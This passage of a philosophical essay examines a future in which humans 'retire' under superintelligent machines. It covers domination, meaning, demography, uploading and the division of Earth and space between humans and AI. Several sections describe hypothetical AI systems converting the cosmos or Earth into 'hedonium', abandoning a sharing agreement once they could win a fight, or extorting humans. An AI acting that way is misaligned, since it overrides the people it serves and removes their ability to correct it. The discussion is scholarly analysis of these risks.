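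A constitution might work better if many machines held each other to it. An ordinary citizen can't defeat an army, but Pettit would not call her a slave, because judges, officials and other citizens would resist an illegal order against her. Retired humans could be in a similar position if machines routinely enforced the law on their behalf. But Sparrow thinks the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and retired humans could not overthrow the machines even if they all acted together. Constitutional limits could therefore reduce domination a good deal, but not remove it. The reduction may still be worth having, since Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees.

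Luck thinks some domination might be acceptable. He points out that a perfectly good God would also be able to interfere in anyone's choices, and that nobody could overthrow him. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should then hope that God does not exist, which many would find hard to accept. Luck also imagines a future in which people corrupted by luxury set out to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten their comfort. In that case, a machine that could overrule them would be better than one that could not. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while leaving someone able to interfere when it is right to do so.

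Luck's everyday example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would also remove the intimacy and care that children need. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children. Parents' power usually ends when the child grows up, but a retired human could end the machines' supervision only by using Moravec's escape clause. Even that might not make her free, because stronger machines in space would then have power over her.

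Luck's example also supports only a limited power. A machine may need to be able to stop people from committing an atrocity, but that is no reason for it to choose what they read or whom they marry. Sparrow's objection remains strong against a machine that could do all of these things, though it is mainly an objection to building one. Once such machines exist, people remain under their power even if they refuse their support.

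### Something to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", the loss of jobs, from "deep redundancy", the loss of reasons to do things even for oneself. Bostrom considers the first problem fairly superficial. As an example of the second, nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles overnight, or to study if a machine could edit the knowledge into their brain.

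For shallow redundancy, Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life. For deep redundancy, he suggests "artificial purpose", in which machines design absorbing challenges for people. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* lists other suggestions of his, including honouring the traditions of one's elders and the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from one person in particular. If a couple want their friend to play the violin at their wedding, a machine can't take her place, even though it might play better.

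Some philosophers, including Thaddeus Metz, think a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would not meet this requirement. He asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, and expects intense pleasure and beauty to make up for any meaning that people lose. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

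Retired humans might avoid some of the deeper problem by limiting technology. Moravec would already restrict how far people on Earth could alter themselves. If voters also banned editing knowledge into brains, a pensioner who wanted to speak Greek would still have to learn it. But the ban would be artificial too, and anyone who resented it could leave.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is more cheerful about losing work, because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, even those who enjoy it. But he worries about automation in the rest of life, which can block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate them, and turn them into "moral patients", who passively receive well-being and change nothing. Moravec's pensioners would be in serious danger of becoming moral patients, since machines would supply whatever they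 wanted.

Danaher considers two remedies. In a Cyborg Utopia, people merge with technology to stay relevant, but he sees practical and ethical risks and thinks the idea is less attractive than it first appears. He prefers a Virtual Utopia, in which people invent and play games and explore virtual worlds. Chess gives his view some support. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play because they want to beat other people. Games don't have to be useful to anyone outside them, but they need opponents, so they would become less rewarding if the best players kept leaving Earth.

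### Money without work

Researchers have studied people who received money they did not earn. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

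But most of those winners had not retired. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini et al., 2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by only about 1.1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,100 less a year.

An American experiment gave similar results. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on 1,000 low-income people chosen at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced employment by about two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. People spent most of the extra time on leisure. A companion study found that early improvements in stress faded by the second year.

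Studies of retirement offer closer evidence about a life without work, but their findings on mortality conflict. *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (Fitzpatrick and Moore, 2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent at 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working. *The Causal Effect of Retirement on Mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2017) examined a temporary offer of early retirement to Dutch civil servants and found that, among men who accepted, retiring early lowered the chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. The Dutch men chose to retire, while some of the Americans may have stopped working because they had lost their jobs or could no longer do them.

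The most discouraging evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Depression. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied it in 1931 and 1932, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. The villagers had much more time to read, and the library had stopped charging, but they borrowed about half as many books as before. Many men could hardly account for how they spent the day. Losing their jobs together did not protect them from this. But they were also poor, and many were still hoping for work, so the study can't separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty and disappointment.

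This evidence suggests that unconditional money doesn't usually make people miserable, and that most people keep working when they can. We learn much less from it about people who have no work to go back to. The lottery winners and the Americans in the experiment lived among people with jobs and could take one themselves, while elderly pensioners can usually look back on a working life. Nobody has studied a rich society in which children grow up knowing that no one will ever need their work, as most of Moravec's pensioners would.

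### How many would leave?

Even a slow trickle of departures could eventually empty the Earth. Suppose 5 per cent of each generation become machines, and the people who stay have just enough children to replace themselves. After *n* generations the fraction left is 0.95^*n*, which reaches one-half when

*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5.

Half the population is therefore gone after 13 or 14 generations, or about 400 years if a generation lasts 30 years. Fewer than 1 per cent remain after 90 generations, or 2,700 years.

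The 5 per cent rate is invented, and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant. Leaving might become more attractive as friends and relatives left. If the rate started at 5 per cent and rose by one percentage point each generation, half the population would have left within eight generations.

Birth rates could matter even more. A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so an average of 2.21 would make up for losing 5 per cent of each generation. But *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) gives the current American average as around 1.66. At that rate, without immigration, a population would halve in about three generations even if nobody became a machine. Retired people might have more children because they would have more time and money, or fewer because they had other amusements.

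The calculation also treats everyone as equally likely to leave. Suppose instead that half the population come from families in which 10 per cent of each generation leave, and the other half from families in which nobody does. The average rate of leaving is still 5 per cent at first. If children always take after their parents, about 61 per cent of the population remains after 14 generations, and the share never falls below half. People who want to leave take their descendants with them, so those who remain come increasingly from families that prefer to stay.

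### The Amish comparison

Moravec expected some of his retired humans to live in a comfortable imitation of an earlier period, "as the Amish today". The Amish are a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology and travel by horse and buggy. Most of their children have stayed in the church, even though their neighbors have cars and telephones.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Amish families average five or more children, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. The number of church districts grew from 200 in 1951, according to the college's *Population Growth*, to 3,285 in 2026.

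Elizabethtown College says that the population doubles about every 20 years, but its recent figures imply slower growth. The increase since 2017 corresponds to doubling every 22 years, and the increase in the last year, about 10,245 people or 2.5 per cent, corresponds to doubling every 28 years. A single year's estimate may be unreliable, but even at this slower rate the population would grow to about 12 times its size in a century.

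In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson said Amish women have an average of 6.1 children. Stone and colleagues also found an average of just over six in two independent sources. One was US government survey data on people who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect that most Amish speak, and the other was a set of directories covering 54,731 Amish households.

Almost none of this growth comes from converts. Anderson and Thiehoff found only 154 outsiders who had joined in nearly a century. According to *Study*, an Amish America blog post about their research, that number equals 0.146 per cent of the baptized members alive in 2010, and many of the converts later left.

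With 6.1 children per woman and 85 per cent staying, each generation is about

(6.1 ÷ 2.1) × 0.85 ≈ 2.5

times as large as the one before. If one retired human in a thousand belonged to a group like this, and everyone else declined by 5 per cent a generation, the group would be a majority within eight generations. This would happen even if everyone who left it joined the rest of the population instead of becoming a machine.

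The strictest members of such a group might eventually outnumber the others. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 per cent of children leave the more traditional Amish groups, compared with about half in the most progressive. With equal family sizes, the traditional group would grow about 23 times as much over five generations. Traditional families may also be larger. Stone and colleagues found some signs of birth control among the Amish as a whole, but none among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without phones.

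Growth like this may not continue. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) calculates that the Amish would need more than 200 years to match the US population at current trends, and says they probably never will. In one Ohio settlement, Amish birth rates fell along with the national rate, although most Amish avoid modern contraception. The post suggests the economy was responsible, because Amish farms and workshops sell to outsiders. If humans retired, machines would presumably make better and cheaper furniture, and the Amish would lose those customers.

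The Amish are also not retired. An article from Mennonite World Review names meaningful work, close families and care for the elderly as reasons why they are content. Many have refused a state pension. In 1965 the US Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security because the Amish consider it the church's duty to look after its own members. A pension from robot companies might weaken a community whose members stay partly because they need one another. If the Amish refused it, they might keep farming and outlast the humans who retired.

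A group that kept growing would run out of room. If the Amish kept multiplying by 2.5 each generation, they would number around four billion in ten generations. They would need farmland, and if they also drew on a fixed pension fund, everyone else's share would shrink. Somebody would then have to limit births or pay for more people, and the machines controlling the fund might decide which.

Conversion is also a stronger temptation than anything the Amish have resisted so far. A young Amish man who leaves gains a car and perhaps a college education, while a young person who became a machine might gain thousands of years of life. The high Amish retention rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many people would refuse conversion.

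### Choosing for oneself and for one's children

If people freely choose to become machines, it is not obvious that anyone has lost anything. Shiller would welcome the change if machine lives were better than human ones. But anyone who thinks an upload is only a copy would consider uploading a voluntary death. Asking the machine afterwards would not settle the question, because a mere copy would also remember being the original.

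Even without this doubt, people would find it hard to make an informed choice. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), compared decisions of this kind to becoming a vampire. Other vampires may recommend it, but becoming vampires changed their tastes, and a person can't find out whether she would enjoy it until it is too late to change her mind. Moravec's rules would make the decision still more final, because people who took the escape clause could not return to Earth. A trial period would help if it were technically possible. A secure income for those who stayed would also help, since nobody would then have to leave because of poverty.

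People who stay behind can lose something too, even if every departure is voluntary. A village school closes when it has too few pupils, and a language dies when its last speakers have nobody to talk to. Each person who leaves may hope that others will keep human life going on Earth, but if enough people leave, the planet will end up empty even though none of them wanted that. This is a good reason to support the communities that remain, though it doesn't give them a right to stop others from leaving.

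Children raise a harder problem because they don't choose where they start. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The parents argued that high school would endanger their way of life. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the case in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) to argue that adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. The high Amish retention rate may depend partly on closing off such choices. Amish youths do decide as young adults whether to join the church, but leaving is harder for a person with eight years of schooling and no close friends outside the community.

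Feinberg's principle favours raising children as humans, since they could become machines later, whereas a child converted at birth could not become human. It also counts against raising them so that they could never seriously consider leaving. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that shaping AIs' desires to make them willing servants would impair their autonomy. His argument is about servants, but a similar worry applies to the copy that Moravec's emigrants might leave on Earth, altered to prefer staying. The worry would be stronger if machines or parents designed a whole generation of children to be content with retirement.

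If parents who have already become machines create machine children, it is less clear that those children could complain. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a choice determining who will exist may leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. A machine child could not have been born human, because the human child would have been someone else. This answers one objection to the parents' choice, but it doesn't apply to children born to people who stayed. If one generation sold the Earth, or voted to convert everyone on it, those children would lose a choice that their parents had been free to make.

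## Should humans keep the Earth, or more than the Earth?

Children born on Earth would also inherit a division of the universe in which they had no say. Some people think a whole planet is too much to give a few billion humans when machines could do more good with it, while others think it is far too little for a species that might have settled other star systems.

### The case for taking Earth as well

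The better-use argument has three premises: people ought to bring about as much value as they can, machine minds would get more value than humans out of the same matter and energy, and machines could use Earth's matter and energy. Anyone who accepts all three has to agree with Shiller that machines should have the Earth. Shulman and Bostrom find that a simple utilitarianism supports the same conclusion. It implies that once super-beneficiaries exist, people ought to give them everything and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful.

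The premise about efficiency is hard to dismiss because it could turn out true in many ways, of which Shulman and Bostrom list nine. Some, like easy copying, depend only on the resources needed to make or run a mind. Digital minds could also be faster. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Other ways depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, engineers might build minds that never get bored and that feel pleasures as strong as our worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that humans did not evolve to feel pleasures that strong. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure.

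If well-being means getting what one wants, engineers could build minds whose desires are easily met, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist. If it consists of knowledge, friendship and achievement, machines might have more of all three. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a coincidence if minds of human size made the best use of matter. Huge numbers of tiny minds or a few giant ones might do better.

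Most of these possibilities matter only if machines can be conscious. Wants are an exception, because a machine can have goals without feeling anything. But it would be strange for humans to give up a planet so that a machine could get its fourteen stars if it felt nothing when it got them.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper fails to distinguish two cases. One digital mind might get more well-being from its resources than any human could, or many ordinary digital minds might get more in total because they outnumber humans. The difference need not matter to someone who simply adds up well-being, but some philosophers compare claims one individual at a time and give no weight to the number of minds. If a woman on Earth would lose her life and each digital mind would gain only a little extra pleasure, they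 would put her claim first however many minds there were. These philosophers reject the premise about maximizing, at least when it means adding up small benefits to different individuals. So does anyone who thinks people have rights that forbid robbing or killing them, whatever others would gain.

Other objectors deny that there is any duty to create happy minds. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. This is a reason not to build super-beneficiaries just for their happiness. Nicholas Agar goes further and treats their strong claims as a reason not to build them at all, because people would then owe them resources that humans need. Both are objections to creating the machines, so they don't apply to a retirement arrangement, which starts after the machines exist. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version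 of Narveson's view gives nobody a reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

People might instead admit that machines would use the Earth better but still claim a right to favour their own kind. States already do something similar when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have defended racial oppression in the same way. They also consider a milder principle, that we owe more to members of our own community, but under that principle an AI that works beside us every day might have a better claim than a distant human stranger. This objection is weaker against a retirement arrangement, because most of the machines would live far from Earth and have nothing to do with anyone on it.

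Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for the life already here and rearranging the rest of the reachable cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. They find the arguments against favouring humans as a species "absolutely compelling", so they can't defend Earth by giving humans priority. They suggest instead that preserving something may have value in itself, and that this value may be greatest for Earth because it is so full of life. If it exceeded the gain from converting Earth, even someone trying to maximize moral value would keep the planet. They call the case for their proposal strong but not definitive. They don't estimate the value of preservation, so this part of the case shows only that keeping Earth might be best.

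A machine that expected humans to make way for it under the better-use argument would also have to make way for its own successor. Baum and Owe imagine machines that discover better designs as they spread outward and then have to decide whether to rebuild the regions they have already filled. They suggest letting each generation of machines keep its region, so that the regions form rings around Earth.

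### Does it help that Earth is small?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom suggested reserving much more than the Earth. He imagined an AI that sets out to do whatever is morally right and discovers that this means producing the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might turn the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because running a human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom said he would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He thought the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms" and that the choice was consistent with giving morality great weight.

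Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagreed. Bostrom's choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere should not count in judging it. Haggstrom supposed that the galaxy could hold 10^24 thriving beings as a reserve, or 10^45 even happier ones if the AI converted it. If the other galaxies contain *V* happy beings either way, the number lost by keeping the reserve is

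(*V* + 10^45) − (*V* + 10^24) ≈ 10^45.

*V* cancels out, however large it is. Haggstrom compared Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one human could give 120 times as much life to digital minds. At that rate, the energy that sustains eight billion humans could support the equivalent of 960 billion lives. On a strict total view, reserving Earth for humans therefore sacrifices about 950 billion lives at any one time, even if the rest of the universe is full of happy machines.

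One could resist this by denying that value adds up so simply. If the value of the whole universe levels off as happy lives accumulate, converting the last galaxy adds almost nothing. But then how bad it is to kill somebody on Earth would depend on how many happy beings live in distant galaxies, which is hard to believe.

Bostrom's own defence was more modest. He admitted that anyone who chose the reserve would not always put morality first, and claimed only that they could still care about it a great deal. Whether that is true depends on whether one measures how much they give up or how much good the rest could have done. Most people would call a man generous if he gave away 99 per cent of his fortune, even if the last 1 per cent could have saved many lives. Haggstrom focuses on the good left undone. He also admits that he shares Bostrom's preference, and says he doesn't know what he would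 do if the choice were his.

Haggstrom's subtraction assumes that keeping the reserve changes nothing outside it. If keeping it does affect the rest, the reserve's small size matters even to a strict maximizer. A hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion suns each contain about 10^22 suns, and Earth has about three millionths of the mass of one, so its share of the total is roughly 3 × 10^-28. If matter is equally useful everywhere, a maximizer should spare Earth whenever doing so makes the rest even slightly more likely to go well. Sparing it might prevent a war, started by people who expected to lose their planet, that would wreck the whole project. The people who kept Earth might also notice a mistake in time to correct it, such as the one Baum and Owe mention, in which an AI that is supposed to maximize happiness fills the cosmos with smiley faces instead.

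This reason holds only while people can still cause trouble or correct mistakes. After that, a maximizer could value Earth only as a hedge, a place where something good would survive if the machines' plans failed, and that is not enough to justify leaving it unconverted. If conversion multiplied Earth's value by 120 when it worked and left nothing when it didn't, it would have the higher expected value unless the chance of failure was above 99.2 per cent.

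### What humans would give up

The objection on humans' behalf is that one planet is a poor share of everything they might have reached. Baum and Owe accept that their proposal rules out expansion beyond Earth's neighbourhood, but they think people would lose little, since life on Earth has so far sent only five probes out of the solar system. But that record doesn't show how much use people could eventually make of the stars. Portugal had no use for Brazil in 1400 and later colonized it.

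Locke's proviso, that whoever takes something from the common must leave "enough, and as good" for others, makes this complaint more precise. Humans easily satisfy it, because they already live on Earth and keeping it leaves the machines nearly everything else. The machines, however, would be claiming territory that nobody yet owned.

Locke was writing about an Earth held in common, so applying his theory to other planets stretches it. But international law makes a similar assumption about space, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of it as their territory. If the machines belong to companies, then the companies' owners are the ones taking it. Locke counted the turf his servant cut as his own property, and he would presumably say the same of an asteroid his robot mined. If the machines belong to themselves, they could claim the asteroid by their own labour,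 but only if they met Locke's proviso that enough and as good is left for others.

At first the machines could easily meet this condition. Locke thought nobody could complain if another man took a good drink from a river and left a whole river behind. A few mines in the asteroid belt would likewise leave plenty for anyone who came later. But once machines had claimed every asteroid and every nearby star, a child born on Earth could claim nothing. If "as good" means that latecomers must have the same chance to take something for themselves, the machines would have broken the rule long before that. Leaving some distant galaxies alone would not be enough to satisfy it. The expansion of the universe would carry those galaxies out of reach while people stayed at home, so somebody would have to go there and hold them in trust.

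Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), preferred a weaker reading because the strict one can rule out all property. If nobody may take the last free piece because that would leave none for others, then taking the second-to-last leaves nothing that others may take, and so on back to the first. On his reading, taking something is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been had it stayed in common. Locke gives this some support by remarking that a king in America, with vast unfarmed land, lived worse than a day labourer in England. A pensioner whom robots support in comfort is like that labourer, because she has no land in space but is better off than if nobody had ever gone there.

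She is much worse off than if people had settled space themselves, as in Bernal's hollow globes. Whether the machines have wronged her depends on which of these she is entitled to compare her life with. Under Nozick's reading, whoever arrives first keeps all of the gain above a low minimum, but it is hard to see why being faster should entitle the machines to nearly the whole universe. The strict reading would leave stars idle for people who may never want them. A fair rule probably lies in between, such as giving each person born on Earth a share of space or of the income from it. The nearest thing in Moravec's scheme is the severance payment, which would buy a home in space, but only for someone who gave up being legally human.

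### How much would be enough?

Some writers have suggested giving humans more than a planet. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies, in which humans get everything, super-beneficiaries get everything, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Their 0.01 per cent sounds stingier than Bostrom's galaxy, but if it means 0.01 per cent of a hundred billion galaxies, it is ten million times as much. With a hundred billion stars in each galaxy and eight billion people, the shares are:

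| Humans keep | Fraction of all resources | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 3 × 10^-28 | none |
| The Milky Way | 10^-11 | about 12 |
| 0.01 per cent | 10^-4 | about 125 million |

These reserves suit different kinds of people. Bostrom hoped the people in his reserve would build new civilizations and could eventually become more than human, so they would not be retired in Moravec's sense. A planet might be enough for people who want to live much as they do now.

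Shulman and Bostrom think the 0.01 per cent split would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible for a total utilitarian, and at least 90 per cent as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view. A simple model shows how both could be true. Let *h* be the fraction of resources that goes to humans. For someone who wants as many happy machines as possible, the value of the outcome is 1 − *h*. For someone who cares about human lives and finds that each extra galaxy improves them less, it might be

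*h* ÷ (*h* + 0.00001).

The constant is invented, and is set so that this person is half satisfied with 0.001 per cent of everything. The table shows how good each split is for both of them, as a percentage of their best possible outcome.

| Share for humans | Value proportional to resources | Value that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.999% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 90.9% |
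| 0% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose that without an agreement the two sides would fight and the winner would take everything. The human side does better with a 0.01 per cent share than with a fight unless its chance of winning is above 90.9 per cent. The machine side does better with the split unless its own chance is above 99.99 per cent. Both should therefore accept the split if the human side's chance of winning is between 0.01 and 90.9 per cent. This is an argument for making a deal beforehand, while neither side can be sure of winning. It does not answer Haggstrom, since a maximizer who could safely take everything still should.

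Humans might be able to get more. Nash bargaining, a standard method for predicting or recommending a deal, picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If both sides would get nothing without a deal, it sets *h* at about 0.3 per cent in this model. Each side then gets about 99.7 per cent of what it could hope for, and humans have 30 times as much as Shulman and Bostrom suggested.

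### Trade between moral views

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call deals like this moral trade. They compare it to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He may end up with most of them even though he owns very little of the world's wealth, because other collectors care less about those coins. In their main example, most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a smaller group wants to maximize total well-being. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get almost everything they wanted.

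Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that people may value some places more than others. This suits a retirement arrangement well, because humans have a special attachment to Earth, while a maximizer might value another planet of the same size just as much. People could trade their claims to distant galaxies, which few of them would ever visit, for a secure hold on Earth.

But people can sell those claims only if they have them, so the fairness of the original division affects whether any later trade can take place. If everyone on Earth began with a recognized share of space, people might trade a few galaxies for a great deal of protection. If the machines owned whatever they reached first, as Nozick's generous rule for first arrivals would largely allow, people would have little or nothing to trade.

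The model also works only because human wants level off. If people, like the machine side, valued resources in proportion to their amount, a share of 0.01 per cent would be worth 0.01 per cent of the whole to them. Humans would reject that share if their chance of winning a fight were higher than 0.01 per cent, and the machine side would reject it if the humans' chance were lower, so both sides would never prefer it at the same odds. Both could still gain by avoiding the damage from a fight. If a fight at even odds would destroy a tenth of everything, each side could expect 45 per cent from fighting, and both would prefer any split that gave humans between 45 and 55 per cent. Each side would then get only about half of what it wants, and humans would have to demand far more than a planet.

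Forethought gives reasons to think that people's wants might not level off. Somebody might want a thousand happy copies of himself twice as much as five hundred, or collect galaxies for the pleasure of owning them, or build larger monuments than a rival. Once people are very rich and have satisfied their easier wants, wants like these may come to dominate. Great wealth has not made people especially generous so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at 5 per cent, and they give away about $50 billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a bargain made early, while people still mostly want things they can get enough of, could therefore satisfy almost everyone, but might be impossible later.

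Sometimes both sides could use the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mostly about wisdom might build a society of beings with plenty of both. They doubt that this would often work for people who want to maximize different things, because the best way to produce one is unlikely to be the best way to produce the other. Similar views may be the hardest to reconcile, since two people who value worship above everything but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

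### People who won't bargain, and people who can't

Some people would refuse any split because they care about what happens in the machines' share. Baum and Owe discuss the view that nobody should alter the cosmos, since natural processes have value even where nothing lives. On this view, every converted galaxy is a loss, and a well-kept Earth can't make up for a hundred billion of them. Baum and Owe reject it because they think a living planet is clearly better than a dead one. A question in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future without recognizably human values may seem empty. People who think machine galaxies are merely empty could still trade them away, but people who think those galaxies are actively bad could not do so without a heavy loss.

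Caring about the other side also invites threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless an animal lover hands over resources. Machines could likewise threaten people on Earth to extort a faction of machines that was fond of humans. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, a few such threats would be enough to cancel most of the good that trade had done.

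Even a split that everyone likes could fail later if one side no longer needs the other's agreement. In the model, a machine side that was certain to win a fight without damage would get 100 per cent by taking everything and 99.99 per cent by sharing. It would have no reason to share unless it cared about humans or about keeping its word. People would be in a much stronger position if they negotiated before building the machines, but they would be bargaining with other people, and the machines would not have agreed to the deal. Baum and Owe hope that their division could settle a dispute like the one between de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans, since it would let one side build its machines and the other keep the Earth.

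Shulman and Bostrom think keeping an agreement is harder than finding a split that suits both sides. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep it. They think this might be fair even if it gives humans more than the best moral theory would allow, and point out that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The rhinos are not a reassuring example, since the northern subspecies was down to two females by 2018.

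Shulman and Bostrom test the fairness of an agreement by asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans. Because digital minds can multiply so quickly, the agreement would have to limit copying or make copies share a vote. Although these limits sound oppressive, Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept similar ones if they could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Building minds to want what suits their builders is more troubling. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a machine some wants, and that a slight preference for respecting humans need not cause it inner conflict or interfere with its other activities. An agreement that relied on this preference would last only if each generation of machines built the same preference into the next.
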